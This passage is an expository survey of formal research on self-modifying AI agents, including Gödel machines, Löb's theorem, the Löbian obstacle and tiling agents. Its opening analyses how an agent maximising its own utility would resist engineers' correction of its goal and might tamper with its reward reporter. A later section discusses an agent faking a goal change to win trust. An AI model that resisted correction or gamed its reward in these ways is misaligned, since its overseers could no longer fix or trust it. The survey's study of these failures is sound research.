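Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, since they measure performance by the utility function the agent maximises. If the engineers left the river below the dam out of the program's goal, a realistic program would resist their correction for the same reason it refuses the trivial goal. A system designed to revise its utility function as it learns what people want would prefer a successor that stops learning. The theorem also doesn't prevent the chess agent from tampering with the program that reports its wins, if its utility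 function counts reported wins. When a realistic agent approves a change, people have reason to welcome it only to the extent that they share the agent's goal.

### Agents that fall slightly short of the best

Premise 1 requires the system to find the best action every time, and no program in a complicated environment can do that. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the model of Everitt and colleagues but give the realistic agent one of four limitations:

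- An ε-optimiser may choose an action whose expected value is up to ε below the best available.
- An ε-misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function may differ from the correct one by up to ε in any situation.
- An ε-ignorant agent optimises perfectly, but its probability for any set of next observations may be wrong by up to ε.
- An impatient agent optimises perfectly, but its discount factor is lower than the correct one.

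The ability to self-modify doesn't increase the worst possible loss for the misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents, and their loss doesn't grow with time. The misaligned agent can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), and the ignorant agent up to 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, these come to 0.2 and about 1.65 out of a possible 10. A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong goal rejects any successor that would do worse by that goal, so its error persists but doesn't grow.

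The ε-optimiser is the exception. By step t, its expected loss over the remaining future can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term grows exponentially because of discounting, and the second is the most any agent can lose. A loss of size δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start can tolerate a much larger loss later.

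For a reservoir program with γ = 0.9, all the reward it could receive from the 67th season onwards is worth at most 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ today, slightly less than 0.01. If the program tolerates an error of 0.01, it may therefore install a successor that begins a line of programs, each installing the next, that control the valve perfectly for 66 seasons and then fail completely. Tětek and colleagues use a series of such policies to prove that their bound is nearly exact. In another of their examples, the loss follows a rare observation instead of a distant date. If the program assigns some extreme flood a probability below one in a thousand, a successor that fails completely in that flood also reduces the expected value by less than 0.01.

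A fixed program avoids this deterioration only if it makes every later decision to within the same ε, which Tětek and colleagues assume it does. A self-modifying program can replace the procedure that kept its errors small, and then ε no longer limits what its successors do.

How worrying this is depends partly on why the agent discounts the future. If people care that little about the 67th season, the loss is trivial by their own standards. But designers often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and people who live below the dam in the 67th season will not count the harm from their flood at a thousandth of its size. However, the bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that typical agents come close to it. Their model allows any modification at any step, has no operators who could correct the system, and does not treat large errors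 as rarer than small ones. With ε set to zero, they recover the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, but only with probability one.

### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Premise 3 can fail even for an agent that makes no mistakes. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. The AI values good treatment more than the reward it would give up. But Alice foresees that it will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has treated it well, so she treats it badly. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it would lose more by breaking a promise than by giving the reward, she can believe the promise, and the AI achieves its old goal better than if it had kept that goal.

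Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can't get the same treatment from Alice by changing only its behaviour, because she responds to its utility function. This is their answer to the objection that an agent could keep its old goal and adopt whatever behaviour serves that goal best. They expect an agent to change its goal mostly when it expects to do better by its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else wouldn't have this reason to change its goal.

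Omohundro had already allowed for changes of this kind. In his talk he mentions an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and reveals it, in order to deter attackers. His 2013 essay adds a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. (His other exceptions are a utility function that refers to its own stored form, and one so large that deleting unused parts saves valuable space.)

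Premise 4 still holds, because the AI compares the two futures by its present goal, and the change is better by that goal. But the case violates an assumption in the proof by Everitt and colleagues, that observations don't depend on modifications. The AI observes Alice's behaviour, which depends on which utility function the AI has. No unchanging policy can produce the same history, so self-modification can raise the best attainable score.

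The case for changing a goal also depends on what other agents do. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that must agree on how to divide $100 or receive nothing. An agent that would find any share below $80 terrible will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both agents have made themselves this way, neither gets anything. An agent could often serve its old goal even better by only pretending to change, so other agents will want evidence that is hard to fake. They may also suspect that hidden code will later restore the old goal.

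A series of such changes can end badly by the standard of the original goal. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an AI whose only goal is paperclips forms an alliance with one whose only goal is thumbtacks, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both. They then meet a powerful third AI whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. By their shared goal, the gain in thumbtacks outweighs the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first AI now works against paperclips, although it approved each change using the goal it had at the time.

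The AI could have protected itself by adding to its first revision a rule against any later change that does worse by the original goal. This resembles Milawa's requirement that later checkers accept only what the first would accept. But here the rule would give a partner less reason to trust a shared goal, because the AI's old goal could still block later changes. An AI might sometimes gain trust by changing its decision theory instead of its goals.

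### What the realistic agent already knows

In all these cases the agent can judge its successor by its present goal, but applying that goal can be difficult. An agent usually defines its goal in terms of its model of the world, and a successor may use a different model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, notes that the old goal may then no longer be well defined. Suppose the reservoir program's goal is to keep "the water level" below a certain mark, and a new model describes the surface as waves of different heights. The program has to decide whether the goal refers to the average height or the highest wave before it can compare the two futures.

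Even with a clear goal, the agent has to calculate V(h′, π′), the value of letting its successor act from then on. Everitt and colleagues assume the agent knows which policy each action installs and works out the consequences without error. Tětek and colleagues allow errors but assume a limit on their size at the start. The worked example gave the successor's 0.2 per season without calculating it.

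The reservoir program would itself have to find that number for the new checker, using Vingean reflection, because it can't work out every verdict in advance. If both checkers rely on the same proof system, this requires self-trust, and knowing which goal to use does not provide it.

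## Requiring a proof before each rewrite, and the Löbian obstacle

A program that cannot predict its successor's choices might still prove something that holds for all of them. A proof can cover situations nobody has listed, whereas fully testing a successor's lifetime performance would take its whole lifetime. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gives this as a reason to build self-modifying systems that rely on proofs. His earlier programs changed themselves first, then undid any change that the measured rewards did not support. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including its proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

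### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

Suppose the reservoir program is a Gödel machine. Its initial software has two parts that share the computer's time. One is an ordinary problem solver, here the existing valve program, which need not be very good. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for better versions of the whole software. The machine's goal is to maximize a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards over the rest of its lifetime.

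The searcher works in a formal theory, T, whose axioms are part of the software. They describe:

- the hardware, by specifying how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the initial software, bit by bit
- the environment, as far as the designers know it, for example a set of possible probability distributions for the inflow
- the utility function, with the value of each reward and the cost of each computation, including the proof search
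- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

Schmidhuber points out that software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since a program can print its own text. The machine can also reason about uncertain events such as the weather. For example, it can prove that a particular inflow has a probability above 0.998 and use that theorem in later proofs.

The searcher runs short programs that write proofs using only a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they cannot insert an invalid step. One instruction reads part of the machine's memory and records the contents as a time-stamped theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

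The proof searcher gives longer proof-writing programs less time. If one of them would find a suitable proof in a certain number of steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of that number. But the constant can be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time. Marcus Hutter's earlier general problem solvers have fixed proof searchers, so they can never get rid of such delays. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher, but only after the slow searcher proves the replacement worthwhile.

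The search succeeds when it reaches what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. For a candidate program q and a time t slightly in the future, this has the form

u(switch to q at time t) > u(keep running the present software at time t).

The machine then checks that t hasn't passed, waits until t, and hands control to q. From then on, q can change almost everything except hardware-reserved items such as the clock. q can even delete the proof searcher, which makes sense if the best strategy is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible. It can also install a new utility function, but only if the machine has proved that doing so is better according to the current one, which makes the machine what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent.

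### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber uses his Global Optimality Theorem to answer the concern that a machine that accepts the first provable improvement might settle for a mediocre one. By this theorem, if T is consistent and can express the utility function, then whenever the machine switches to q because it has proved a target theorem, starting q has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

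The short proof starts from the fact that continuing to run the present software includes continuing to search and making whatever switches the search leads to. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore already includes every alternative the machine would find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that a consistent T would not prove it.

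For this last step, the theorem requires T to be sound, at least about statements of this form. Consistency is not enough, since a consistent theory can prove false statements.

"Globally" also means only that the new program must beat what the present software would go on to do. An even better program may exist that the present searcher would never find, or would find too late. Accepting a small improvement doesn't rule out a larger one, though, because q may go on searching. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent with an empty fridge has half an hour until the shops close. It can prove that it should leave now and work out the details of the route on the way.

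Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, but he doesn't think this puts it at a disadvantage compared with people. A later paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, repeats his claim that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either.

People often asked Schmidhuber what stops later rewrites from undoing the good of the first. He answered that the proof of the target theorem already covers them, because the utility of switching to a new program q includes the effects of every rewrite that q later makes. The machine therefore doesn't need separate proofs about the improvement, the improvement of the improver, and so on. But this makes the target theorem much harder to prove. If q has its own proof searcher, the machine has to prove that q will do well when it acts on proofs that nobody has found yet.

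### From "proved" to "true"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A property tiles if agents that have it do not prefer to change it in themselves or their successors, so it repeats across generations like the pattern on a tiled floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites the 2013 paper for studying tiling in agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion.

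Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action will achieve its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. By examining the successor's code, it can prove:

If the successor takes an action, the successor has proved that the action achieves the goal.

But it needs to prove:

If the successor takes an action, the action achieves the goal.

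To get from one statement to the other, the agent must accept that whatever the successor proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the agent's inability to accept this the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares show where the argument fails, using their suggester-verifier agent, which takes its default action unless it has a proof that a suggested action is at least as good. The defaults come from a fallback policy, which can be as simple as "do nothing". The suggester can be very intelligent without having to be trusted, because a checker examines every proof it submits.

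Let EU(o, a) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observing o, and let f(o) be the default action. The required theorem is

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

The checker needs only a definition of EU in the language of T to recognise a proof about EU. It never calculates these utilities.

The designers can argue for this agent without knowing what the suggester will propose. They reason that after any observation, the agent takes either the default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. Since what T proves is true, they conclude that the agent always does at least as well as its fallback policy.

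### Approving a successor of the same kind

Suppose the reservoir program is a suggester-verifier agent, and its suggester proposes a new version with a faster suggester and a better fallback policy. The new version still uses T. The present default action is to keep the current settings, with an expected utility of 0.80. The new version will face an ordinary season with probability 0.9 and a flood season with probability 0.1. Its fallback policy would earn 0.85 in an ordinary season and 0.55 in a flood season, which gives

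0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.82.

T can prove that this is better than 0.80, given suitable axioms about the weather and the valve. But the new version will also act on suggestions. If it accepted one that earned 0 in a flood season, its expected utility would fall to 0.765, which is less than the program would get by keeping its current settings. The program therefore has to prove that no suggestion the new version accepts will do worse than the new fallback policy.

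The obvious approach is for the program to reuse its designers' argument. T can prove from the new version's code that, after any observation, the new version will take either its default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. The designers would complete the argument by adding that whatever T proves is true, but the program has to derive this from the axioms of T.

It doesn't need the step for every statement in mathematics. For each observation and each action, let A be the statement "after this observation, this action is at least as good as the new default". The program needs T to prove, for every such A,

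if A is provable in T, then A.

An exact copy of the current program would raise the same difficulty, so the program cannot use this argument to approve its own continued operation either.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. Let T be a theory whose axioms a machine can recognise and which includes enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. Write □A for the statement, in the language of T, that A is provable in T, and read the arrow → as "if … then". Löb's theorem is:

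If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

For example, if T doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes), then T also can't prove the statement "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true."

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A. T can verify the proof by calculation.
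- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, one more step of modus ponens yields a proof of B.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A. This is fact (a), carried out within T.

It also uses Gödel's method of constructing self-referential sentences. For any A, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A. Roughly, L means "if this sentence is provable, then A".

Now assume that T proves □A → A. Then T also proves each of these lines:

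1. L → (□L → A), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → A), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → □□L, by (c).
5. □L → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → A, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, from line 6, because L is equivalent to it.
8. □L, from line 7 by (a).
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

The first five lines show, without using the assumption, that a proof of L would give T a proof of A, whatever A is. The assumption then lets T replace "A is provable" with "A" in line 6. Line 6 is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L, and A follows whether or not it is plausible.

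Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is "0 = 1". The statement □A → A then means that T is consistent. If T proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

### The reservoir program's two options

The designers could add the missing statements to T as axioms, since Gödel's method lets axioms refer to the theory they belong to. One of the new axioms would let T prove □A → A, where A is the statement "in a flood, holding the valve shut is at least as good as the new default". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove A. In the next flood, the new version's suggester could submit the nine-line argument as its proof, and the checker would have to accept it.

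The same argument works for every other observation and action. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, T would prove that the new fallback policy is the worst possible policy, so the checker could accept anything. This happens even if the designers add only the statements about actions and not the one about 0 = 1. If T can also prove from the shape of the valley that holding the valve shut is worse than the default, then T is inconsistent and proves every statement.

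The designers could instead leave T unchanged, for example as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally take to be consistent. The program is then safe from absurd proofs, but it cannot complete the argument for the new version. Unless it finds another proof, it must take its default action and forgo an improvement that its designers can see is real.

The engineers have a valid argument for the new version that the program cannot reproduce in T, which bears on Schmidhuber's claim that people will find no good rewrite where the machine can prove none. Löb's theorem still applies to the engineers, though. Their argument uses a stronger theory, T plus the assumption that T is sound, and that theory cannot prove its own soundness either. If they gave the program this stronger theory, it could approve a successor that uses T but not, by this argument, one that uses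 the stronger theory. Schmidhuber could therefore fairly reply that people and machines face the same kind of limit. But the limit depends on the theory they reason in, so a machine confined to T may miss improvements that its designers have good reason to make.

The Löbian obstacle can also prevent mistakes. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent that trusts its successors too readily may put off a task forever, because it keeps concluding that a later version will do it.

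### Why Gödel machines meet the obstacle

The suggester-verifier agent becomes very similar to a Gödel machine if its fallback policy is to remain an agent of the same kind. Fallenstein and Soares argue from this similarity that the Löbian obstacle also affects Gödel machines. A Gödel machine's target theorem compares making a rewrite with not making it, and both sides of the comparison cause problems.

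If the candidate q is another Gödel machine with the same theory T, the value of switching depends on the rewrites that q will later accept. The present machine cannot prove that T is consistent, so it has no general proof that those rewrites will be good. This complicates Schmidhuber's suggestion that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small amount of time the change takes. A faster searcher is an advantage only if it finds good rewrites, and with inconsistent axioms it might only reach a disastrous one sooner. The machine needs a proof that excludes this possibility, even if its engineers trust the axioms.

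The problem with staying is less obvious, because it arises even when q does no reasoning that the machine would have to trust. Suppose q is a fixed valve program, simple enough for T to prove that its utility is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The machine still has to prove that staying as it is has a utility below 0.9, and staying as it is means remaining a Gödel machine that acts on proofs in T.

If T were inconsistent, every target theorem would have a proof. The searcher might find a proof that uses the contradiction and install whatever program the proof was about, which could be terrible or could be the best possible, with a utility of 1. T cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot use a consistency proof to rule this out. Without some other upper limit on the value of staying, it cannot prove that q is better.

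Schmidhuber also offers a version of the target theorem with ≥ in place of >, so the machine can accept any rewrite that does no harm. This version still requires an upper limit on the value of keeping the current code. The suggester-verifier agent avoids that requirement if its fallback policy is simple, such as leaving the valve alone, because evaluating a fixed action in T doesn't require reasoning about what else T might prove. This gives designers of proof-based systems a reason to choose a fallback that doesn't depend on proofs.

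Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion that a Gödel machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback is too strong for at least some environments. Schmidhuber describes one in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, while the machine's initial software is still in a long preparation that earns nothing. If q starts pressing at once, it gets the maximum at every step. The present software, however soon it finds its next proof, will waste several steps before it can switch. T can prove this by following the software through those steps, whether or not T is consistent. But the proof works only because the reward has a known maximum and q reaches it immediately, which the valve program, with a utility of 0.9, does not.

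### Rewrites that a proof can still support

Löb's theorem blocks one general argument for accepting a successor, which infers that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it. Other proofs about particular rewrites may still succeed.

With a simple fallback policy, the reservoir program can approve a new valve formula in the ordinary way. The formula is a calculation, and T can prove how it behaves at every water level and inflow. Its behavior does not depend on what T can prove, so the program relies on the soundness of T only when it acts on the proof it has found.

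A successor that does rely on proofs may also pass if the program can compare it directly with the present version. Suppose a rewrite reduces the computer's electricity use, and T proves that both versions would send the same signals to the valve and accept the same later changes at the same times. The new version is then better by the electricity it saves. Any later change that turned out to be a disaster would have been one under the old version too. Milawa's checkers passed by such a comparison. The method becomes harder to apply as the two versions differ more, and it cannot approve a checker that is valuable because it proves things the old one never could.

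The program can also accept a successor's conclusions one at a time. If it has a proof of A in T, it can check the proof and act on A without relying on the general principle that whatever T proves is true. So it could install a much more intelligent suggester, keep the old checker, and require a proof with every suggestion. But it cannot use the designers' argument to approve the suggester and a new checker together, before seeing any particular proof. The old checker is also already too slow for some good proposals, and a more intelligent suggester might send it longer proofs.

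If one of these methods fails to approve a successor, that doesn't show the successor is unsafe. The engineers can still install the new version without a proof for reasons of their own, such as their confidence in ZFC. If they want the program to approve such changes itself, they can give it a theory that proves a weaker theory sound, and let it build successors that use the weaker theory. Each successor would then be able to prove less than the version that built it, which Fallenstein and Soares consider an undesirable trade-off for the ability to self-modify.

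## Attempts to restore self-trust within formal logic

If the reservoir's designers still want the program to trust its successors, keeping out the absurd proofs may not be enough. A program can trust its successors too much even if nobody submits such a proof, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an agent that only has to press a button.

### The button that nobody presses

The agent's one goal is to press the button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same code. It reasons like this:

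1. Suppose the agent does nothing now.
2. At the next step it will either press the button or do nothing again, and it will do nothing only if it has found an argument that a later version will press.
3. If it presses, it achieves the goal.
4. If it has found such an argument, the argument is correct, so a later version will press and achieve the goal.
5. The agent achieves the goal either way, so it can do nothing now.

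The agent faces the same situation at the next step and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button, a problem known as the procrastination paradox.

Step 4 is mistaken because the argument that the later version finds is this same argument, which relies on an even later version having found it too. The forum post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates this with a mathematician who claims to have proved a theorem. Her proof relies on her advisor having proved it, the advisor's proof relies on her own advisor having proved it, and so on without end, so nobody has ever proved the theorem even though infinitely many people have a proof.

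In the formal version, pressing has a utility of 1, and doing nothing has whatever utility the agent's later behaviour achieves. If the agent's theory includes the principle that all its own theorems are true, the agent proves that doing nothing is as good as pressing. An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this proof, so it presses by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. They add that the informal argument needs only enough trust in a successor, not formal proofs, and it has reappeared in a probabilistic system.

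A repair therefore has to let a program approve safe rewrites without letting it put off a task forever. Soundness is enough to prevent endless delay here, because if the agent never presses the button, "doing nothing is as good as pressing" is false, and a sound theory doesn't prove false statements. Some repairs provide only consistency, which is not enough to prevent the delay.

### Theories that count down

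The simplest repair, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is a series of theories in which each theory after the first has axioms stating that whatever the previous one proves is true. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds these axioms about T₀, T₂ adds them about T₁, and so on. No theory in the series asserts its own soundness, so they avoid the inconsistency that Löb's theorem would otherwise imply. All of them are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a certain kind of very large set) exists, which is also the usual assumption for showing that ZFC is consistent.

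A reservoir program that uses T₇ can approve a new version that uses T₆, by the same argument its designers would use. The new version can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the program uses T₀ and can't approve any more versions in this way. An agent with the button can also delay only seven times, because the version with T₀ has no proof that waiting is as good as pressing.

The designers can instead start with T₁₀₀₀, or with a theory that includes every theory in the series. A program with the combined theory can approve a successor that uses any Tₙ, but it has to choose a particular n, which then decreases with each later successor.

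The countdown continues even if nobody changes the code, because on the embedded view, leaving the code alone is one way of choosing a successor. If the program has to justify its own continued operation by this argument once a season, T₇ lasts for seven seasons. Engineers who trust T₇ could reinstall it every few years, which may be sensible for a dam, but then the engineers approve the stronger theory rather than the program.

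### Sequences that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, T₂ proves that T₃ is sound, and so on. Each theory extends Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. But Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013) that these theories are unsound. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that the theories in any such sequence have only nonstandard models. This means that their axioms are true only of number systems with extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest.

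An example with programs and buttons shows why. Suppose each theory in the sequence has a program, and program i presses its button unless Tᵢ proves that some later program will press. Tᵢ proves that program i + 1 either presses or refrains because Tᵢ₊₁ proves that a later program will press. Since Tᵢ also proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, it proves that some program after i presses in either case. Program i therefore doesn't press. This holds for every i, so no program presses, and every theory has proved something false. The theories can still be consistent, because in a nonstandard model a program with a nonstandard index presses.

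Fallenstein's note describes a repair that he found with Paul Christiano, an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. This is enough to trust the next theory when it proves a statement of the form "for every t, such and such is true", where a computer can check each case. If such a statement is false, some case fails, and the theory can prove that failure by calculation. Proving the general statement as well would make the theory inconsistent, so a consistent theory of this kind never proves a false statement of this form.

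A program can trust its successor's proofs of statements such as "At every time t, the valley is dry", provided a computer can calculate what the reservoir and the program will do. The successor can trust its own successor's proofs in the same way, and this can continue indefinitely. "The agent will press the button at some time" has a different form. If it is false, waiting will never reveal this, so the agent cannot use its successor's proof of it as a reason to delay.

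Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of expected utility over an unlimited future can also be put into the form the restriction requires. With a discount factor of 0.9, as in the earlier example, no program can earn more than 10 in total. A new version is at least as good as the default if, after any number of seasons, its earnings so far plus the most it could still earn are at least the default's earnings so far. Suppose the default earns 0.7 per season and the new version only 0.6. After 23 seasons the new version has earned about 5.47 and could earn at most another 0.89, for a total of 6.36, while the default has already earned 6.38. If a program is worse than the default, a finite calculation like this one can show it, so a consistent theory cannot prove that the program is at least as good.

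This repair permits safe rewrites without endless delay, but only for goals that have a deadline or lose value with time. Designers have to replace a goal like "press the button eventually" with one of these. The restriction seldom matters much, since people usually want things done by some date.

Trust about more complicated statements cannot be passed from theory to theory indefinitely. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) begins from a known result about 2-consistency, a stronger property than consistency. No computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. This limit applies to a self-modifying program because it has to generate its successor's axioms. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that for a still stronger kind of soundness, which covers certain statements about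 all sets of numbers, no such endless sequence exists, whether or not a computer could list it.

Trust also adds nothing to what T₁ can prove. If T₁ trusts T₂ about some statement and T₂ proves it, then T₁ can verify the proof and so prove the statement too. By approving such a successor, the reservoir program can reach conclusions faster, including some it would never have had time to reach, but they all follow from its own axioms.

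### A theory with an unspecified number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's method for letting every successor use the same theory. The name comes from the programming technique of writing one piece of code that works for many types of data. In a simple version, the theory T has a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms don't specify. Under the extra axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and T proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

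Suppose the reservoir program acts only when T proves that its action will cause no flood for the next κ steps. It considers a successor with the same theory and the same rule, and it has checked directly that the handover itself causes no flood. If κ is 0, there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise, the successor will act only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps. By the extra axioms, the action really is safe for κ − 1 steps, and the handover adds one more, for a total of κ. T therefore proves that installing the successor is safe for κ steps, and the successor can use the same argument in turn.

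Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because T doesn't imply that its theorems are true of κ itself. When κ is 0, the extra axioms are trivially true, so everything T proves is true of 0. The extra axioms are therefore true when κ is 1, so everything T proves is true of 1 as well, and so on for every whole number.

The designers can conclude from this reasoning that the program will never cause a flood, because a theorem about κ holds for every number. The program can't reach the same conclusion. T can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, so the program can establish only that it is safe for some number of steps, possibly zero. The argument also doesn't let the program leave the button to a successor. "Some version presses the button within κ steps" is false when κ is 0, so T can't prove it from the successor's goals, and the program has to press the button itself.

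### Acting on what is assertible

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) starts with a smaller problem. A machine may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant to look for proofs in the machine's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Since the machine can't infer A from "A is provable", it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it can already predict that the check will succeed. Sometimes it can't do this, because the proof that A is provable is short but the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

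Letting the machine act on "A is provable" as it would on A is not enough, because the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half, and then it still couldn't act. Telling the machine to ignore all mention of provability fails too. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that if it proves its own consistency, it proves 0 = 1. Removing the references to proof turns this harmless theorem into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to saying that PA is inconsistent.

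Weaver's solution replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but omit the principle that whatever is assertible is true. That principle would imply that every justification is correct, including those that rely on the principle itself. He also drops the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, because justifications can refer to each other in a circle. Without these two assumptions, the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" no longer produces a contradiction.

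A system built in this way on a theory S proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if A justifies an action, so does "A is assertible." This lets the machine act on its assistant's report without reading the proof, which would save the reservoir program's slow checker from having to check some long proofs.

The rule for action is safe only if S is sound. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that such a sentence is assertible. If S is merely consistent, the system may prove that "0 = 1" is assertible, and then the rule permits every action. The designers therefore have to establish that S is sound before they give the program the rule.

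An assistant that only thinks is an easier case than a new checker, which acts. Weaver suggests turning the harder case into the easier one by forbidding the second agent to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The reservoir program could then replace its suggester any number of times, but it could not replace its checker, which is the change that raised the problem in the first place.

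For successors that do act, Weaver offers a construction with an endless list of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The first agent has to prove that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₁ ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …", κ₁ times). Its successor has to prove the same with κ₂, which is one less, so the first agent can approve the successor. Every finite part of the list is consistent, so the whole list is too. But an endless descent can't start from an ordinary whole number, and Weaver concedes that the construction is nonstandard. The derivation also requires only that each successor act in some way, and activating another successor counts as acting. It therefore doesn't rule out a chain in which every agent activates the next and none does anything about the goal.

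### Giving up knowledge of one's own knowledge

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for a condition of Löb's theorem that an agent could do without. The proof of the theorem needs a self-referential sentence and the three facts about provability. Ahrenbach reads □A as "the agent knows A" or "the agent believes A", and the facts then become principles about the agent:

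- It knows every theorem of its logic.
- If it knows A → B and knows A, it knows B.
- If it knows A, it knows that it knows A.

The usual logics of knowledge include all three, along with the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. If such an agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every sentence, including the false ones.

Ahrenbach gives up the last principle in the list, which philosophers call positive introspection. He keeps self-reference because people can think about sentences that refer to themselves, and he expects any advanced artificial agent to do the same. The other two principles belong to every standard logic of this type. Positive introspection is also the least plausible of the three, since a realistic agent doesn't always know whether it knows something. In one of his logics, an agent believes A only if it considers it possible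 that it knows A. He rejects the stronger condition that the agent must believe it knows A, partly because this would bring back positive introspection for beliefs.

Without positive introspection, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at its fourth line. But the reservoir program can't do without this principle. When □A means that T proves A, and T includes enough arithmetic, the principle is true of T and provable in T. Ahrenbach's proposal can therefore help only an agent whose knowledge isn't provability in such a theory.

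Even then, knowledge leads to a contradiction called the knower paradox, which doesn't depend on positive introspection. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know L, which makes L true. But this argument proves L in the agent's logic, and the agent knows every theorem of its logic, so it knows L after all. Ahrenbach proves his logics sound for ordinary models of knowledge, in which no sentence can behave like L. An agent that can form such sentences has to give up something else as well, such as the claim that its knowledge is always true or that it knows every theorem. The paradox doesn't carry over directly to belief, because beliefs can be false, so the proposal may still work for belief. But an agent that may believe falsehoods has less reason to trust its successor's beliefs.

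### Chocolate and successors

The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces all this to a toy problem with two possible questions. Someone either asks a program X whether it would like some chocolate, or shows it the source code of a program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. Saying yes to chocolate stands for safe behaviour, such as keeping the valley dry. For simplicity, X can always find out whether PA proves a given sentence.

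X can win easily by saying yes to chocolate and rejecting every successor, but then it never improves. It can also accept only exact copies of itself, but then it rejects any program that differs from it only in a trivial detail.

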